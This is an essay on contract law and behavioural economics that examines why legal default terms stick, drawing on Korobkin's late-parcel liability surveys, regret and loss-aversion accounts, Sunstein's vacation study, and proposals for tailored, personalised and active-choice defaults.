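If parties prefer whichever term applies when they do nothing, a clause in a form contract should be able to take the place of the legal default. Korobkin returned to liability for late parcels and told students that NextDay and Gifts, Inc. had agreed to start from a standard contract drafted by their trade association's lawyers. For 33 students, the form limited NextDay's liability, but the law would impose full liability if the companies removed the clause. These students wanted at least $7.24 a parcel to remove it. For another 25, the form imposed full liability, and the law would limit it if the clause were removed. These students would pay at most $4.08 a parcel to remove it.

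Those prices are close to the $6.96 and $4.46 that students named when the law was the starting point. The students who had a form were therefore about as reluctant to give up its clause for the law's rule as other students had been to give up the law's rule for a new clause.

Taken alone, this could be another network benefit, since a trade association's form is widely used. Korobkin's argument depends on both experiments together. In one, students preferred the legal default to the industry's usual term, and in the other they preferred the industry's form to the legal default. Both times, they preferred the term that would apply if nobody acted. The comparison isn't perfect, because one experiment concerned impossibility and the other late parcels. But Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found something similar outside contract law in 1992. Their subjects thought people would feel worse about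 a bad outcome if they had acted to preserve the status quo than if they had let it change by doing nothing.

Lawyers who negotiate large deals also seem to start from something other than the law. Buccola and Hoffman, in *Precedent Terms*, argue that sophisticated parties treat recent deals as the presumptive baseline and contest departures from them. They give a different reason, which is that the parties cannot reliably estimate what a change in such a term is worth and so cannot trade it against the price. Nyarko (2021), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, describes "a distinct apathy" among commercial parties towards using their contracts to settle how they will resolve disputes. Apathy would keep a default in place, but it can't explain the students' answers, because the survey made every student put a price on the change.

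### Loss aversion and regret

The term "inertia" describes what negotiators do but doesn't explain why they do it. One possible cause is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People judge losses relative to a reference point, and a default term could serve as that reference point.

Suppose a lawyer expects full liability to cost NextDay $5.60 a parcel and weighs losses 1.25 times as heavily as gains. If the default is limited liability, giving it up is a loss, so the lawyer wants 1.25 × $5.60 = $7.00 in return. If the default is full liability, getting rid of it is a gain of $5.60, but the discount NextDay must give in return is a loss, so the lawyer will offer at most $5.60 ÷ 1.25 = $4.48. These prices are close to the students' averages of $6.96 and $4.46. The match is not evidence for loss aversion, because anyone free to choose both the expected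 cost and the weight on losses can reproduce any two averages.

Korobkin preferred an explanation based on regret. A lawyer who agrees to change a term takes a risk and will regret the change if it turns out badly. To avoid this, the lawyer wants a better price before agreeing. If the term is worth c and the fear of regret adds r to the cost of acting, the lawyer will accept no less than c + r to give the term up and pay no more than c − r to obtain it. For late parcels, this gives c = $5.71 and r = $1.25.

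This explanation works only if people expect to regret actions more than failures to act, and there is good evidence that they often do. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about two investors who had each missed out on $1,200. Mr Paul had considered switching his shares to another company but decided against it, while Mr George had switched. Of those asked, 92 percent thought Mr George would feel more regret. Janet Landman told similar stories about students who changed classes, workers who changed jobs and families who changed their holiday plans. Between 79 and 88 percent expected those who had made the change to feel worse. One possible reason is that people find it easier to imagine not having done something than having done one of the many things they did not do.

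The hope of feeling pleased with a successful change may offset only part of the fear of regret. Landman's subjects expected a student who got a high grade after switching classes to be happier than one who got it without switching, but this difference was much smaller than the one for regret.

People sometimes regret failing to act more than they regret acting. When Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked people what they would do differently if they could live their lives again, most mentioned things they had failed to do, such as working harder at their education. Korobkin replied that a contract term is more like the investors' choice, because its consequences become fairly clear afterwards. That seems reasonable for a clause on late parcels, but less so for a clause about an event that may never happen.

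Bar-Hillel and Neter's experiment helps separate regret from loss aversion. Nearly everyone would swap a pen, but most people kept their lottery tickets. Regret explains the difference, because a ticket given away might win, while nobody will ever discover that the pen they gave away was better. Loss aversion does not obviously explain it, because someone who gets an equally good ticket in return has lost nothing.

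A coffee mug is a harder case for the regret account because its owner knows exactly what it is. Korobkin suggested that the owner is still uncertain whether he will want the mug next week. This explanation lets the theory cover the mug experiments but makes it harder to refute, since people can be unsure of their future wants in almost any exchange.

### What happened when the cost was certain

Regret has no role if nothing can go wrong, so Korobkin tried to remove the uncertainty. He told two more groups that NextDay had insurance covering every claim that the excuse would otherwise have blocked. In one group, of 29 students, giving up the excuse would raise the company's annual premium by $75,000, and in the other, of 28, obtaining it would lower the premium by the same amount. Both groups should therefore have named a price close to $75,000.

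| What the students read about the excuse | Least NextDay should accept to give it up | Most NextDay should pay to get it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | $188,000 | $56,000 | 3.4 |
| A new law reversed the default last year | $139,000 | $31,000 | 4.5 |
| Most contracts replace the default | $63,000 | $20,000 | 3.2 |
| Insurance fixes the cost at $75,000 | $39,000 | $69,000 | 0.6 |

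The gap disappeared. The remaining difference ran the other way and was not statistically significant, but the change from the earlier versions was significant. Korobkin took this as support for the regret account, but cautioned that he had also given the students a number to settle on, $75,000. The earlier versions gave no number, and this one might have drawn the two averages together whether or not anyone feared regret.

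But both averages are below $75,000. The buyers' average is easy to understand, since a lawyer might want NextDay to come out slightly ahead, but the sellers' average is not. A lawyer who lets NextDay accept $39,000 to take on a $75,000 bill is advising it to lose $36,000. Removing the fear of regret should lower the sellers' price to the cost of the term, but no further. Having a number to settle on should have pulled the price towards $75,000, not to about half of it.

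A few students may have lowered the sellers' average by misreading the question as how much to charge on top of the higher premium. A geometric mean is very sensitive to small answers. If 25 of the 29 sellers had asked for exactly $75,000, four answers of about $650 would be enough to bring the average down to $39,000. Most sellers and buyers would then have agreed closely, as the regret account predicts. But most sellers may instead have been willing to make concessions to please a customer worth $400,000 a year in profit, which could have hidden a remaining preference for the default. The averages do not show which happened, so the disappearance of the gap is weaker evidence for regret than it first appears.

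Even if the sellers had answered $75,000, the result would not favour regret over loss aversion, because the insurance gave the excuse a stated cash value. Students in the Cornell mug study showed no reluctance to trade redeemable tokens, which also had a stated cash value.

Regret should also matter less when negotiators will never learn how the rejected term would have worked out. Psychologists have found that people choose differently between gambles depending on whether they expect to learn the result of the one they reject. Chris Guthrie found that people expected litigants to be less willing to settle if they would never learn what a court would have decided. None of the students in Korobkin's experiments would see how NextDay's contract turned out, so any regret they avoided was imaginary. He thought real negotiators would therefore be more biased towards inaction than his students.

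### Suspicion of unusual proposals

Fear of regret concerns the negotiator's own feelings about a change. In *On the Stickiness of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar and Pottow (2006) considered how the other side would react to someone proposing a change. They used "stickiness" to mean a reluctance to depart from a default beyond what the cost of changing it and the value of its terms can explain. They counted customary terms as defaults, as well as legal ones.

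Takeo Sakai's review for Japanese labour scholars, *任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響* (坂井, 2009), describes an earlier example by Kathryn Spier that the reviewed article built on. An athlete has more to fear from an injury than the team does, so both could gain from a contract that guarantees some pay after an injury in return for a lower salary. But if such guarantees are rare, a team may conclude that any athlete who asks for one is injury-prone, and demand a larger pay cut than the guarantee is worth. Athletes who foresee this do not ask for the guarantee.

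The shop and the carrier can end up in the same position. The shop would pay up to $10 a parcel for full cover, which costs the carrier $6. Suppose some other shops send much riskier parcels, for which full cover would cost the carrier $30, and the carrier can't tell the shops apart. If it thinks one in four shops asking for cover is risky, it expects an average cost of 0.75 × $6 + 0.25 × $30 = $12. It will want at least $12, which is more than the ordinary shop would pay, so the ordinary shop won't ask. That leaves only the risky shops, and the carrier has good reason to charge them $30. The default stays in place, and the ordinary shop and the carrier miss out on a joint gain of $4, although neither has changed its mind about what cover is worth.

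Ben-Shahar and Pottow then reversed the example, so that injury guarantees are standard and an athlete offers to do without one. The offer suggests that the athlete rarely gets hurt, which is good for the team, but the team may also wonder whether the athlete intends to avoid injury by not playing hard. When a proposal can have several meanings, the other side may pay most attention to the worst. Suspicion could therefore keep a guarantee in contracts where it is standard, just as it could keep one out where it is not.

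Ben-Shahar and Pottow called the underlying worry fear of the unknown. People who deal with strangers risk being taken advantage of. Conventional behaviour reassures them, while an unusual request suggests that something may be wrong. They linked this fear to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Someone with this aversion would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix of the two.

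A rational shop may keep quiet because it expects the carrier to react badly. The carrier's reaction may also be rational, as in the numerical example, where it works out an average. A default can therefore stick without any bias, although Ben-Shahar and Pottow's version of the account includes one, ambiguity aversion, which departs from the usual economic model of rational choice. The default doesn't change how much the parties want the term in either case.

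Suspicion is also self-reinforcing. The fewer people depart from a default, the stranger a departure looks, and the less willing the next person is to propose one. If departures become common, they stop being alarming and parties stop favoring the default. The inertia theory does not predict this, because it holds that negotiators prefer the term that applies if they do nothing, however many others have replaced it.

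Korobkin's variants can be read as a partial test of whether suspicion of requests explains why parties keep default terms. Gifts, Inc. made the request under one default and NextDay under the other, so suspicion could have produced the original gap. It could also explain why insurance removed the gap, because a lawyer whose client pays a fixed premium need not worry about what the customer might be hiding. But suspicion should have faded in the version where most shipping contracts already contained the requested clause, yet the ratio between the prices hardly changed. Suspicion also cannot explain why people keep mugs when nobody will draw conclusions from a trade.

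Evidence from real employment contracts is thinner. Ben-Shahar and Pottow compared California and Virginia, where employers can by default dismiss workers without giving a reason. The two states interpret employment contracts differently, so employers have different degrees of freedom to do this. If one state's version were more efficient, employers there should have departed from it less often. But employers departed from the default equally often in both states, and some in each state kept it. Sakai thought the limited data left this conclusion open to dispute. Inertia and regret would produce the same pattern, so the comparison is better evidence that defaults stick than that suspicion is why they stick.

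### The default as advice

People may also infer something about a term from the fact that it is the default. In 2006 the psychologists McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein argued that people often take a default as a recommendation by whoever chose it, which is called implied endorsement. When the Kansas Board of Education began requiring parents' consent for sex education, which children had previously taken unless their parents objected, parents could reasonably have inferred something about the board's opinion of the class.

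Lawyers could read a legal default in the same way. A student who knows nothing about the cost of an impossibility excuse might assume the legislature had thought about it. On this view, a default should be most persuasive when people trust its source and know little themselves, and should lose its influence if the source says it is not a recommendation.

Implied endorsement explains several of Korobkin's results at least as well as inertia does. Students had reason to follow the new default over the old one because the legislature had deliberately chosen it only last year. They also had reason to follow a trade association's form, since lawyers who know the industry write it. They didn't need advice about an excuse worth exactly $75,000. The version in which most contracts replace the default is harder for implied endorsement to explain, because the gap persisted even though the industry's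 practice was evidence against the law's apparent advice. Korobkin did not ask the students whether they took the default as a recommendation.

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, did ask such a question, but about light bulbs rather than contracts. They told adults in an online panel to imagine that a contractor had just renovated their home and fitted 18 new bulbs. Some read that the bulbs were incandescent and cost $9 in total. Others read that they were compact fluorescent bulbs, which use less electricity and cost $54 in total. The contractor offered to replace them with the other kind without charging for labour.

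Among the 190 people in the first experiment, 44 percent chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, but only 20 percent did when fluorescent bulbs were. People then rated their agreement with possible reasons for their choice, such as that the contractor seemed to want it, that most people would choose it, or that it was easier. None of these ratings predicted whether they kept the default. But people may not know why they chose something, or may not like to admit that they followed a hint, so this is weak evidence against implied endorsement. A contractor who offers to change the bulbs for free also gives little sign of preferring either kind.

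Changing a default takes effort, both to decide what one wants and to make the change. In a model by Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, described in Public Citizen's *Bar-Gill & Ben-Shahar Paper*, the cost of becoming informed can keep consumers with a poor default. But effort did no better as an explanation when Dinner and colleagues timed the decisions of 126 people in their second experiment. If people kept the default to avoid thinking, the faster ones should have kept it more often. Yet 57 percent of the faster half and 62 percent of the slower half kept it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

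### Which reasons come to mind first

Dinner and colleagues thought that the default affected how people reached a decision. They drew on query theory, which Johnson and others had earlier applied to the endowment effect. According to this theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about keeping a mug and what is good about having the money instead. Answering the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the next. People who own the mug start with reasons to keep it and so think of more of them, while buyers start with reasons to keep their money.

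A default could determine the starting point in the same way. To measure this, Dinner and colleagues had people list their thoughts about the choice and label each one as for or against one of the bulbs. A thought supports the default if it is in favour of the default or against the alternative. They then calculated

Order = 2 × (median position of thoughts supporting the alternative − median position of thoughts supporting the default) ÷ number of thoughts.

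Suppose someone lists four thoughts, and only the first two support the default. The median position is 1.5 for those two and 3.5 for the others, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1, the highest possible. If the thoughts alternate, starting with one that supports the default, the score is 0.5. A second measure compares how many thoughts support each side.

In the first experiment, people thought of more advantages of the fluorescent bulbs, and thought of them earlier, when those bulbs were the default. Their thoughts also strongly predicted their choices. In the half of the sample whose thoughts leaned most towards fluorescent bulbs, 6 percent chose incandescent ones, compared with 54 percent in the other half. But this does not show that the thoughts caused the choices, because people who already prefer fluorescent bulbs will naturally list their advantages. The problem is worse in the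 second experiment, where people listed their thoughts after choosing and may have been justifying their choice.

The third experiment is more informative because it controlled the order of people's thoughts. Another 126 people had to list all their thoughts supporting one kind of bulb before those supporting the other. When they began with the default, it changed the share choosing fluorescent bulbs by 39 percentage points. When they began with the alternative, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Making people think about the alternative first seemed to remove the default's influence.

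But each of the four groups had only around 30 people, so the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 24 points either way, roughly as large as the whole default effect in each of the first two experiments. Asking people to begin with the advantages of the alternative may also have hinted that they should take it seriously. Even so, the result is better evidence of a cause than the lists alone. It also suggests a test for contracts, which neither Korobkin nor Dinner and colleagues tried. A lawyer who writes down the case for full liability before reading what the law provides should be less attached to limited liability.

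Query theory also changes what it means for a default to alter a preference. It holds that a person works out how much they value full liability when the question comes up, and that the default influences the result, whereas the older view assumes they already have a value that the default raises or lowers. Someone who thought about the same bulbs in a different order might sincerely want the other kind.

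### Which explanations involve a change in what the party wants

*Switching the Default Rule*, an article on employment law that includes a survey of law students about vacation time, asks whether a sticky default reflects a genuine change in values or something else, such as employees' confusion. The answer depends on why the default sticks, and two of the explanations fall between these possibilities. A lawyer who fears regret may think no better of limited liability than before but still not want to be the one who gives it up. A lawyer who takes the default as advice has the same aims as before but a higher opinion of the term. More than one explanation can be true of the same contract.

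| Explanation | Why the party keeps the default | Does the party want the term more? | What should loosen the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and information costs | Changing the term, or learning whether to, takes too much trouble | No | A cheaper or simpler way to change it |
| Learning and network benefits | Courts and lawyers know a widely used term better | Only for its familiarity, not for its content | Wide use of the alternative |
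| Loss aversion | Giving up the term feels like a loss | Yes | A choice in which neither term is the starting point |
| Regret avoidance | The negotiator fears having made a change that goes wrong | Not for its content, but the negotiator wants to avoid making the change | Certainty about what each term will cost |
| Suspicion of unusual proposals | Asking for a change would make the other side wary | No | Frequent departures by other parties |
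| Implied endorsement | The default looks like a recommendation | Yes, because the party thinks better of it | A clear statement that it is not a recommendation |
| Query theory | Reasons for the default come to mind first and crowd out others | Yes, at least while deciding | Thinking about the alternative first |

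## Choosing a default rule when the rule affects what parties want

A judge who uses the hypothetical bargain to fill a gap in a contract looks for the term the parties would have agreed on. If people want a term more when the law supplies it, the answer depends on which default the judge imagines them bargaining from, and that default is what the judge is trying to choose.

Suppose a carrier values limited liability for late parcels at $7 a parcel when that is the default, but at only $4.50 when the default is full liability. The shop values full liability at $6 a parcel under either default, and negotiating costs nothing. The carrier's values are close to the averages that Korobkin's students gave.

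| Default | Carrier's price | Shop's price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Wants at least $7 to give it up | Would pay up to $6 to change it | Limited liability stays |
| Full liability | Would pay up to $4.50 to change it | Wants at least $6 to give it up | Full liability stays |

A judge will conclude that the two companies would have kept whichever rule the judge imagines them starting with, whether limited or full liability. Posner's version of the test does not help, because it assumes complete knowledge of the future and costless negotiation but does not specify a starting rule.

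Looking at real contracts does not help either. In 1995 J. Hoult Verkerke defended the American rule that employers may dismiss workers without giving a reason, partly because only about 15 percent of employers and employees contracted around it. Korobkin calls this method highly suspect. In the parcel example, nobody would contract around either rule, so a lawmaker who used the method would approve whichever rule was already in force.

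Korobkin's alternative is to predict what most parties would choose if there were no default, though he admits the risk of error is high. In the example, the prediction depends on whether, without a default, a carrier would value limited liability at more or less than $6, which his survey did not measure.

### Two more weeks of vacation

Cass Sunstein found a larger gap in a survey published in *Switching the Default Rule* (2002). He asked two groups of about 75 law students to imagine that they had accepted a $120,000-a-year job at a law firm, in a state that guaranteed two weeks of vacation. One group read that the firm would allow two extra weeks for a lower salary. The other read that state law already gave them the extra weeks, but that they could waive them for more pay. Both groups read that bargaining could not harm them.

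The median student without the extra weeks would give up $6,000 for them, while the median student who had them wanted $13,000 to waive them. Sunstein left out about four students who said no sum would be enough. He notes that the true gap is therefore larger, though four high answers among 75 would barely change a median.

The wording may have contributed to the gap. Students who had the extra weeks read that they could give them up only by "explicit, noncoerced agreements", which suggests that legislators thought the weeks important and expected employers to press workers to give them up. Some students may have taken that as advice about what the weeks were worth.

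Suppose the two weeks would cost the firm $9,000 in lost work. Under the first rule, the firm wants $9,000 and the student offers $6,000, so the student works. Under the second, the student wants $13,000 and the firm offers $9,000, so the student takes the vacation. Economists call an outcome efficient if no further trade would benefit both sides, which is true of both outcomes here. Sunstein concluded that when bargaining is free and the default affects what people want, lawmakers cannot use efficiency to decide which default to choose.

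But the default changes the outcome only if the extra weeks cost the firm between $6,000 and $13,000. Two weeks' pay at that salary is about $4,600. If that were all the firm lost, the student would buy the extra weeks under the first rule and keep them under the second.

### Whether the extra value should count

Lawmakers could choose between the two efficient outcomes if they knew what the extra $7,000 represented. People who have a right to the vacation may get more out of it, or they may be confused about what it costs them to keep it. A student who turns down $12,000 gives up as much money as one who pays $12,000, but it may not feel that way. Sunstein suspected that in many settings the gap comes from this confusion and from bargaining habits. If so, the $6,000 is the better guide to what the vacation is worth, and the gap is no reason to give the right to employees.

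Korobkin took the attachment more seriously. He didn't think it was irrational for parties to give up some money to keep the status quo. But he pointed out that they had not chosen the status quo, and that a different default might have given them both the more valuable term and the comfort of keeping things as they were.

This argument needs the attachment to be the same on both sides, as it is in the parcel example. Suppose limited liability is worth $5.75 to the carrier apart from any attachment, full cover is worth $6 to the shop, and whoever has the default term values it $1.25 more. A limited-liability default then produces $7 of value and a full-liability default produces $7.25. The attachment cancels out, so lawmakers should choose full liability.

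If only the carrier becomes attached, as in the table, limited liability produces $7 and full liability produces $6. Limited liability is the better default if the attachment counts as a benefit, but full liability is better if it doesn't. The $5.75 is only an assumption, the midpoint between the carrier's two prices.

Sunstein offered another approach, which he knew was controversial. If any rule will influence what workers value, lawmakers cannot simply defer to workers' preferences and may as well ask which preferences would be good to have. He suggested that it would be good for workers to place a high value on safe workplaces, time with their families and provision for retirement. This approach avoids the circularity but gives up the aim of the hypothetical bargain, which was to let the parties' own wishes decide. It also requires more trust in lawmakers than many people have.

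### Majoritarian and penalty defaults reconsidered

Korobkin argued that the content of a default can matter in any contract, even when the parties can bargain easily and neither is hiding information. He described default rules as "quasi-immutable". Parties will still replace a default, but only when they would gain a lot by doing so.

He thought this strengthened the case for majoritarian defaults. Reluctance to change a term works like a transaction cost, because it leaves some parties with a term that suits them less well. A majoritarian default reduces this problem because fewer parties need to change it. But this reluctance also makes the majority's preference harder to identify, since low rates of opting out no longer show that a default suits most people.

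Penalty defaults work less well, because they depend on the party that dislikes the default speaking up. If a shop with unusual losses would pay up to $6.50 for full cover but expects a carrier attached to the default to demand $7, it has no reason to raise the subject, and the carrier doesn't learn about the unusual losses. Lawmakers can often tell in advance which contracts are expensive to negotiate, such as those with many parties. Korobkin thought it would be much harder for them to predict where attachment to the default would outweigh the gain from changing it.

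Sunstein gives a reason why employment law may be an exception. Pauline Kim found that employees generally believe that employers can dismiss them only for good cause, but the default in most of the United States lets employers dismiss them without it. If the law protected workers from dismissal without good cause unless they waived that protection, employers that didn't want to be bound by it would have to ask for a waiver, and workers would learn whether they were protected. The well-informed side would then have to raise the issue, and large employers are used to drafting such clauses. But Sunstein also noted that workers might refuse to sell a protection that does them little good, and end up with a worse package of pay and benefits.

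### Letting a court fit the term to the parties

Korobkin's preferred solution was the tailored default, which instructs a court to supply whatever term suits the particular parties, so they don't know in advance which term they will get. The Uniform Commercial Code does this when it fills a missing price with a "reasonable price". Korobkin drafted a similar replacement for the *Hadley* rule. A party that breaks a contract would owe whatever consequential damages are reasonable in the circumstances, taking into account which side could better have avoided the loss or insured against it.

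A carrier that signs under a tailored default does not know whether its liability is limited, so it has no term to become attached to. The drawbacks are uncertainty for the parties and more work for the courts, which must examine each dispute individually. Korobkin therefore recommended tailoring for events that rarely happen, such as those covered by an impossibility excuse.

Korobkin conceded that parties might instead treat the custom of their industry as the status quo, and his own experiment with a trade association's form makes this seem likely. But he argued that an industry's custom would at least suit its members better than a rule for everyone.

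With a tailored default, the judge still has to work out what the parties would have wanted. Under Korobkin's draft, the judge looks at costs, which partly avoids this problem. The price an insurer would charge the shop and the cost of extra care to the carrier do not depend much on which rule applied when they signed. Few such facts exist for a term like vacation time, whose value depends mostly on how much somebody enjoys it. A judge could look at what similar employees had chosen, but the default in force at the time may have influenced their choices.

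### Defaults drawn from data about similar people

The same difficulty affects proposals to tailor defaults by computer. Porat and Strahilevitz's *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* begins with the rules for dividing the property of people who die without a will. They cite research in which 55 percent of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34 percent of married mothers. One explanation is that widowers are more likely than widows to remarry and spend the money on a second family. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that the law could use different defaults for men and women, and eventually fit the default to each person's wealth, occupation and shopping habits.

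People could learn in advance what this kind of default provides, which is an advantage over a tailored term that a judge works out after a dispute. But people can also become attached to a default they know about in advance.

The data on wills come only from people who wrote them. Porat and Strahilevitz assume for simplicity that people without wills have similar wishes, but say this needs testing, since people who die without a will tend to be younger and poorer. The existing default may also have affected who is in the data, because people content with how the law would divide their estate had less reason to write a will.

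Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, expects many personalised defaults to come from people's own past choices, as when a travel website stores a customer's seating preference. If the site first gave every customer a window seat unless they asked for another, a customer who never changed it would have a record of choosing window seats, which the site would then use as their personal default. The record would look like a preference even if the customer had never thought about where to sit.

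Asking people directly avoids some of this. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019) surveyed a census-weighted sample of American adults about what they expect companies to do with their data and what they would prefer. They found that people disagree about common uses of data. But expectations are a doubtful basis for a new default, because people form them partly by seeing what companies already do.

Porat and Strahilevitz have a more promising idea. They would recruit a small group of "guinea pigs", give them plenty of information about the possible terms and plenty of time to choose, and then give everyone else the terms chosen by the guinea pigs who most resemble them. This should remove inertia and ignorance from the data, but the guinea pigs would still know the current law when they chose. Their choices would be more trustworthy if the organisers gave different guinea pigs different starting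 terms and checked whether this affected what they chose. Porat and Strahilevitz's discussion of objections to their proposal includes adaptive preferences, which people form to fit what is available to them.

### Making the parties choose

Lawmakers can also decline to supply a term. Under a non-enforcement default, a court will not enforce a contract that leaves a certain point open. Korobkin's example is the Code's rule that a contract for the sale of goods must state a quantity. He argued that such a rule overcomes any attachment to the status quo, because people who have gone to the trouble of making a contract strongly prefer having one to having none.

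This is a reasonable rule for quantities, which buyers and sellers rarely forget, but it would be harsh for liability after a flood or a strike. Many parties would still forget to address it and then lose a contract that both had wanted. A party that regretted the deal could also use the gap to escape. Even parties who remembered would have to spend time negotiating over an event that will probably never happen.

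The equivalent for consumers and employees is active choice, in which a person has to pick an option before going further. Sunstein sees a stronger case for it when the people affected differ a lot, or when whoever would set the default knows little about them or has interests of their own. Requiring a choice also prevents people from ending up with an option through inertia.

The main objection to requiring people to choose is the effort. Few people buying a phone want to decide on every setting, and the seller would have to explain them all. People may also choose badly in technical matters. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who points out that richer people have many decisions made well for them, while the poor must take responsibility for far more of their lives. On this view, requiring another choice can burden people even if it respects them.

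Even without a default, the way a choice is presented can influence it. Sunstein describes a study by Punam Anand Keller and others of people's stated intentions to get a flu shot. Some people could tick a box if they intended to get one, while others had to tick either "I will" or "I will not". More people said they would get the shot when they had to answer. The share was highest in a third version, where people who refused had to tick a statement that they accepted a greater risk of flu and did not want to save $50.

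If Korobkin's inertia theory is right, commercial negotiators who have to specify a term will treat the clause in the first draft as the status quo. A non-enforcement rule would then shift the default's influence from the legislature to whichever company writes that draft, and that company may have less reason to be fair.

### Easy and demanding ways to opt out

Lawmakers choose the content of a default and also decide how hard it is for parties to contract out of it. Ayres named the rules for contracting out "altering rules", and they can be very easy to satisfy. American law adds several promises of quality to a sale of goods, and a seller can remove them by writing that the goods are sold "as is". At the other extreme, clauses that departed from the terms of a French ordinance on marine insurance took effect only if the parties wrote them by hand.

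Ayres usually advises keeping it easy to opt out of a default. He proposes that a court deciding a case under a default rule should tell the losing side what wording would have produced the other result, so that future parties can use it. But easy opt-outs also let people agree to things they have not understood. Requiring people to copy out a clause by hand makes them slow down and read it. Such a requirement is justified when people who leave the default by mistake lose more than those who stay by mistake, and when it deters few people with good reason to leave.

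Lawmakers may also want to discourage opting out when it harms other people. Ayres gives an example with 100 pairs of parties who would all prefer a term other than the default. That term is worth $5 to each of 80 pairs and $100 to each of the other 20, and each pair that adopts it harms outsiders by $20.

| Cost of opting out | Pairs that opt out | Gain to the parties | Harm to outsiders | Spent on opting out | Net gain |
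|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $2,400 | $2,000 | $0 | $400 |
| $5.01 | 20 | $2,000 | $400 | $100.20 | $1,499.80 |
| $100.01 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The middle rule is best because it stops the 80 pairs that would gain less than the harm they cause. Ayres calls a default with a deliberate obstacle of this kind "sticky", using the word more narrowly than Ben-Shahar and Pottow.

His example assumes that the default doesn't affect what the parties want. Suppose instead that people will leave a default only if leaving gains them more than $6. The 80 pairs would then stay even if opting out were free. The other 20 would leave, for a net gain of $1,600, ignoring any discomfort they felt about the change. Adding the $5.01 obstacle would not keep any more pairs in the default and would waste $100.20. Lawmakers who ignore the default effect may therefore create unnecessary obstacles.

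They may also overestimate how well a default will protect people. In 2010 the Federal Reserve barred American banks from charging fees for overdrafts on checking accounts unless the customer signed up for overdraft cover. Banks disliked the rule. Citing research by the law professor Lauren Willis, Sunstein reports that they made signing up as simple as pressing a button on a cash machine. One bank's form invited customers to tick "yes" to "keep my account working the same". The legal default was no cover, but the form presented cover as the status quo, and many customers signed up.

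An altering rule cannot solve the circularity, because it affects only parties who are already trying to opt out of the default. In the parcel example, the carrier and the shop would keep whichever default applied, even if changing it took one word. An easy opt-out does limit the damage from a badly chosen default, since parties who would gain a lot from another term can still get it.

### Where the hypothetical bargain still gives an answer

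The test fails only when the two terms are close in value. If the shop in the parcel example valued full cover at $9 instead of $6, it would pay the $7 the carrier wanted for cover, and if it already had cover, it would refuse the carrier's $4.50 to give it up, so the parties would end up with full liability under both defaults. If the shop valued cover at $3, they would end up with limited liability under both. The judge has no answer only when the shop's value lies between $4.50 and $7.

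The default decides the outcome over a wider range if both sides become attached to the term it gives them. Suppose limited liability is worth c to the carrier and full cover is worth s to the shop, and each adds r to that value when selling and subtracts r when buying. Starting from limited liability, they will change the term only if s − r is at least c + r. Starting from full liability, they will change it only if c − r is at least s + r. The default decides the outcome whenever c and s differ by less than 2r, which is $2.50 a parcel if r is $1.25. A judge confident that one term is worth more than the other by a larger amount than that can use the hypothetical bargain without choosing a starting point.

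Comparing how many people opt out of each default can sometimes show which one is better. Sunstein suggests that if 2 percent of people opt out of one default and 50 percent opt out of its opposite, the first is probably better. That is good evidence when the two opt-outs are equally easy and nobody is pushing people towards one of them. If hardly anyone leaves either default, the comparison is weak evidence of what people want, and finding out takes a more careful analysis of their choices.

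Sunstein favors the default that most people would choose if they were adequately informed. He argues that people can accept this standard whether they care most about efficiency, welfare, autonomy or fairness. The term that informed parties would endorse may differ from the one they would have reached by bargaining. A student who values vacation more because the legal default seems like a recommendation might stop doing so after learning that the legislature had no view. Another who overlooked the cost of turning down $12,000 might reconsider once somebody pointed it out.

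Information will not always be enough, since Korobkin's students disagreed about late parcels even when they had the same cost estimate. A fairer test of informed endorsement would show people both versions of the question, tell them how answers usually differ, and ask which price they endorse. Neither Korobkin nor Sunstein did this, so we don't know whether people would settle on one price.

When the default affects what parties want, the cost of choosing the wrong one depends on how strongly they are attached to the default term. For late parcels, the better term can be worth at most $2.50 more per parcel than the other, but the default applies to a great many parcels. For vacation time, the uncertain range runs from $6,000 to $13,000 per employee, which is too much to ignore. If asking what the parties want does not resolve that uncertainty, lawmakers can still compare the rules on other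 grounds, such as how they affect outsiders and what they cost to run.

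## When default terms fail to stick, and how large the effect is

Korobkin found his gap of $2.50 a parcel among law students who advised an imaginary client and had no money at stake. From 2002 on, other researchers changed those conditions, and some found no gap. Outside the laboratory, American banks persuaded many customers to leave a default that regulators had expected them to keep.

### Agents and shared responsibility

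In *Endowment Effects Within Corporate Agency Relationships*, Arlen, Spitzer and Talley (2002) asked whether people still become attached to an entitlement when they hold it as part of working for a firm. They used university coffee mugs, which had produced a large endowment effect at Cornell. They told subjects to think of themselves as agents of a firm and had them trade mugs for cash with that firm, for their own benefit. The subjects showed no significant endowment effect. A further test suggested that agents value an entitlement mainly for what they can get in exchange, much as a shopkeeper values stock.

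Korobkin's students also acted for a firm, yet they did show a gap. One reason may be that NextDay can sell limited liability only to Gifts, Inc., so even a lawyer who thinks like a trader has no market price to go by. The two tasks also carried different risks of blame. Little could go wrong for the subjects who traded mugs, and they answered to nobody for the result, whereas NextDay's lawyers could lose their client.

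*Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?* (Arlen and Tontrup 2015) develops the point about blame into a theory. Arlen and Tontrup agree with Korobkin that the endowment effect comes largely from anticipated regret, but add that people regret only decisions they feel responsible for. Someone who shares the decision with others should therefore find it easier to trade. They tested two ways of sharing it, acting through an agent and voting, and most subjects traded under each. Some subjects chose these arrangements in order to share the responsibility. Arlen and Tontrup conclude that the law rarely needs to correct for the endowment effect, because people who hold entitlements usually trade through such institutions.

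This conclusion may be too broad for contract terms. A company that hires a lawyer shares responsibility for the contract, but the lawyer bears much of it. If the company then judges the lawyer by how the contract turns out, the lawyer, who sets the price, has reason to fear regret. That would produce results like Korobkin's. The theory predicts a smaller gap if several lawyers vote on the clause, or if the client makes clear that nobody will be blamed for a bad outcome. A version of the NextDay survey could test both predictions.

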